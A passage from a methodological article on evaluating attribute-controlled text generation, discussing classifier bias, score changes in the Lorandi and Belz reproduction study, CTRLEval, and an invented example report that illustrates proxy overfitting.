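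PPLM's high topic score from DeBERTa probably has a different cause. The DeBERTa topic classifier is four yes/no classifiers, one per topic, and Lorandi and Belz took whichever topic had the highest probability. If the science classifier tends to give higher probabilities than the others on generated text, it will favor systems that write only about science. Consistent with this, DeBERTa's scores are 15 to 16 points higher than the average of the other two classifiers for PPLM and CAT-PAW, and 5 to 12 points lower for Prior CTG, GeDi and the two prompted models. The study doesn't break each classifier's scores down by topic, which would settle the question.

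### Shared data and averages

The sentiment results allow a rough check of whether systems score higher on classifiers that share their guide's training data. PPLM's guide was trained on SST sentences, as were DistilBERT and T5, but PPLM scored about the same on DeBERTa as on those two classifiers. BOLT, which adjusts token probabilities to satisfy a classifier, used a guide fine-tuned on Yelp, the source of DeBERTa's training data. It scored 63.2% on DeBERTa, between its 62.6% on T5 and 65.0% on DistilBERT. Neither system shows an obvious advantage, though differences in how strict the classifiers are could hide a small one.

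This check is impossible for topics because all three classifiers were trained on AG News. GeDi and Prior CTG use the same four topics as AG News, and the version of GeDi in the Attribute Alignment experiments was trained on that dataset. If both systems were trained on it, they may have learned the same definition of "world" news as the classifiers. Prompted models received only the name of the topic. Some of the 28-point lead over LLaMa2 could therefore come from matching AG News's labels and style.

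Lorandi and Belz average three classifiers to reduce the bias from any single one. This works well for errors that differ between classifiers, but it only dilutes an advantage from exposure. Suppose exposure raises a system's score by e points on m of k classifiers. The average then rises by

e · m / k

A 15-point advantage on one of three classifiers still adds 5 points to the average. If all three share the generator's training data, the full 15 points remain in the average. Adding classifiers reduces the advantage only if the new ones don't share that data.

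The method of combining classifier scores can also decide a close ranking. GeDi leads Prior CTG by 3.5 points on DistilBERT and T5 together, but trails by 1.4 when the average includes DeBERTa. A majority vote of the three puts GeDi ahead again, by 97.4% to 92.4%. The researchers rejected majority voting because DistilBERT and T5 agree with each other more than with DeBERTa and would often outvote it. The separate scores for each classifier, which they also report, are more informative than either summary.

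### When a new evaluation changes the score

Eight of the new scores can be compared with originally reported scores on prompt sets with the same name. Each new score is an average over the three classifiers, while each original score came from one.

| System | Attribute | Original | New | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% | −44.9 |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1% | 76.5% | +27.4 |
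| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% | −15.2 |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% | +13.2 |
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% | −8.1 |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8% | 89.7% | −8.1 |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% | +3.4 |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% | −2.1 |

Five scores fell and three rose. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what systems can do. That may be true, but a lower score doesn't show that the original system had overfitted to a classifier, because both the texts and the classifiers changed.

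The largest fall may be a configuration error. The appendix lists DExperts with alpha set to 0.0. Alpha multiplies the difference between a model trained on text with the attribute and one trained on text without it, so a value of zero would turn steering off. The results look like those of unguided text, with all three classifiers between 50.3% and 50.5%. The published settings don't prove that the run used that value, but a configuration error is more likely than a real 45-point loss of control.

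This one result also strongly affects the overall comparison. The correlation between original and new scores is 0.31 across all eight pairs, but 0.74 without DExperts. With only seven pairs, the higher figure is uncertain.

The scores for Multi CTG, a system for controlling several attributes at once, also suggest a failed run. Its output matched the requested sentiment 50.1% of the time, the requested topic 24.9% and both 12.5%. Text generated without regard to the requests would score 50%, 25% and 12.5%.

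The small increase in PPLM's score comes from comparing tests that differ in several ways. The original 78.8% includes picking the best of several samples, while the new settings list one sample per prompt. The original 64.4%, for gradient steps alone, is a closer comparison and makes the increase about 18 points. The new test also used 35 prompts instead of 15 and put the requested attribute in front of each one. A word such as "positive" at the start of the prompt could steer GPT-2 without the classifier.

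Prompted models were sensitive to such details too. Adding two examples to the prompt lowered LLaMa2's average sentiment score from 90.7% to 82.1% and Falcon's from 79.8% to 65.8%. For the web openings and PPLM prompts, the positive example was a sentence about the cooling of the moon's interior, and the negative one gave the size of a test sail. Both sentences are neutral, so they may have taught the models to ignore the requested sentiment.

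BOLT's 15-point fall is a more plausible case of overfitting, because a classifier guides BOLT directly. To test this, a researcher could score the original texts with the new classifiers, which would isolate the effect of changing the classifier. Scoring the new texts with the original classifier would show how much the texts had changed. Lorandi and Belz have released their new texts, so this comparison needs only the original classifier.

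### CTRLEval, a metric without an attribute classifier

A metric that isn't trained on labelled examples of the attribute can't pick up accidental patterns from them. *CTRLEval* (Ke, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) builds such a metric from PEGASUS, a language model trained to fill in missing text. To test for positive sentiment, the metric adds a phrase such as "It was ___" to the generated text and compares the probabilities PEGASUS gives to "good" and "bad" in the blank.

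One phrase could easily be misleading, so CTRLEval combines 72 variations for sentiment and 32 for topics. It gives more weight to variations in which PEGASUS finds the label words likely. Writing P_j(a) for the probability of the word for attribute a in variation j, the weighted score simplifies to

score = Σ_j P_j(requested attribute) / Σ_j Σ_a P_j(a)

Suppose "good" and "bad" have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 in one variation, and 0.01 each in another. The score for positive sentiment is 0.07/0.10, or 0.70. Averaging the two variations' scores, 0.75 and 0.50, would give 0.625.

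Ke and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 360 sentiment texts and 960 topic texts from four systems, including PPLM and GeDi. Five people rated each text from 1 to 5. The scores' correlation with the average rating was 0.29 for sentiment and 0.52 for topics, so a linear fit would explain about 8% and 27% of the variation in ratings. Even so, CTRLEval outperformed baselines that included trained classifiers, one of which was 94% accurate on film reviews.

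This correlation is too weak for judging individual texts with CTRLEval, especially for sentiment. Averaging over many texts would reduce random errors but not consistent ones, such as scoring one system's style too highly. The correlation also depends on the phrases and the model. With fewer phrase variations, the correlation with topic ratings was lower and less stable, and replacing PEGASUS with another model, BART, slightly weakened the agreement on sentiment.

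CTRLEval can still make the same errors as a guiding classifier, either because of their pretraining or because both react to the same cue words. None of the four systems had used CTRLEval as a guide, so the experiment doesn't show how it would perform on text optimised against it. Prompted language models such as the GPT-5 classifier in Saaro and colleagues' experiments can now do the same job, and they need the same checks against human labels.

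### A model report

The following results are for an invented sentiment-control system. Its guiding classifier is a two-class BERT model fine-tuned on Yelp. Held-out classifier B is also a two-class model, but it has different pretraining and was fine-tuned on tweets. Held-out classifier C is a prompted language model that can also output "neutral".

In each run, the researchers generated one text for each of 1,000 neutral prompts, requesting positive text for half and negative text for the other half. They fixed the guidance strength beforehand, using other prompts and another classifier. People labelled 300 random texts from each run as positive, negative or neutral, without knowing which run a text came from.

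| Measure | Unguided | Guided | Gain in points, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding classifier | 50% | 93% | 43 ± 3 |
| Held-out classifier B | 50% | 61% | 11 ± 4 |
| Held-out classifier C | 34% | 46% | 12 ± 4 |
| Human labels | 35% | 48% | 13 ± 8 |
| Median perplexity | 28 | 41 | |
| Distinct word triples | 87% | 79% | |

Classifier B's gain is 0.26 times the guide's. Their error rates on unguided text would predict a ratio of about 0.94 without overfitting. A short report of these results could read:

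> On 1,000 neutral prompts, guidance raised control accuracy by 43 points when measured with the guiding classifier, but by only 11 and 12 points when measured with two held-out classifiers. The share of texts that people judged to have the requested sentiment rose by 13 points (95% interval 5 to 21). Most of the guiding classifier's gain was therefore proxy overfitting, and the real improvement was modest and came with lower fluency and diversity.
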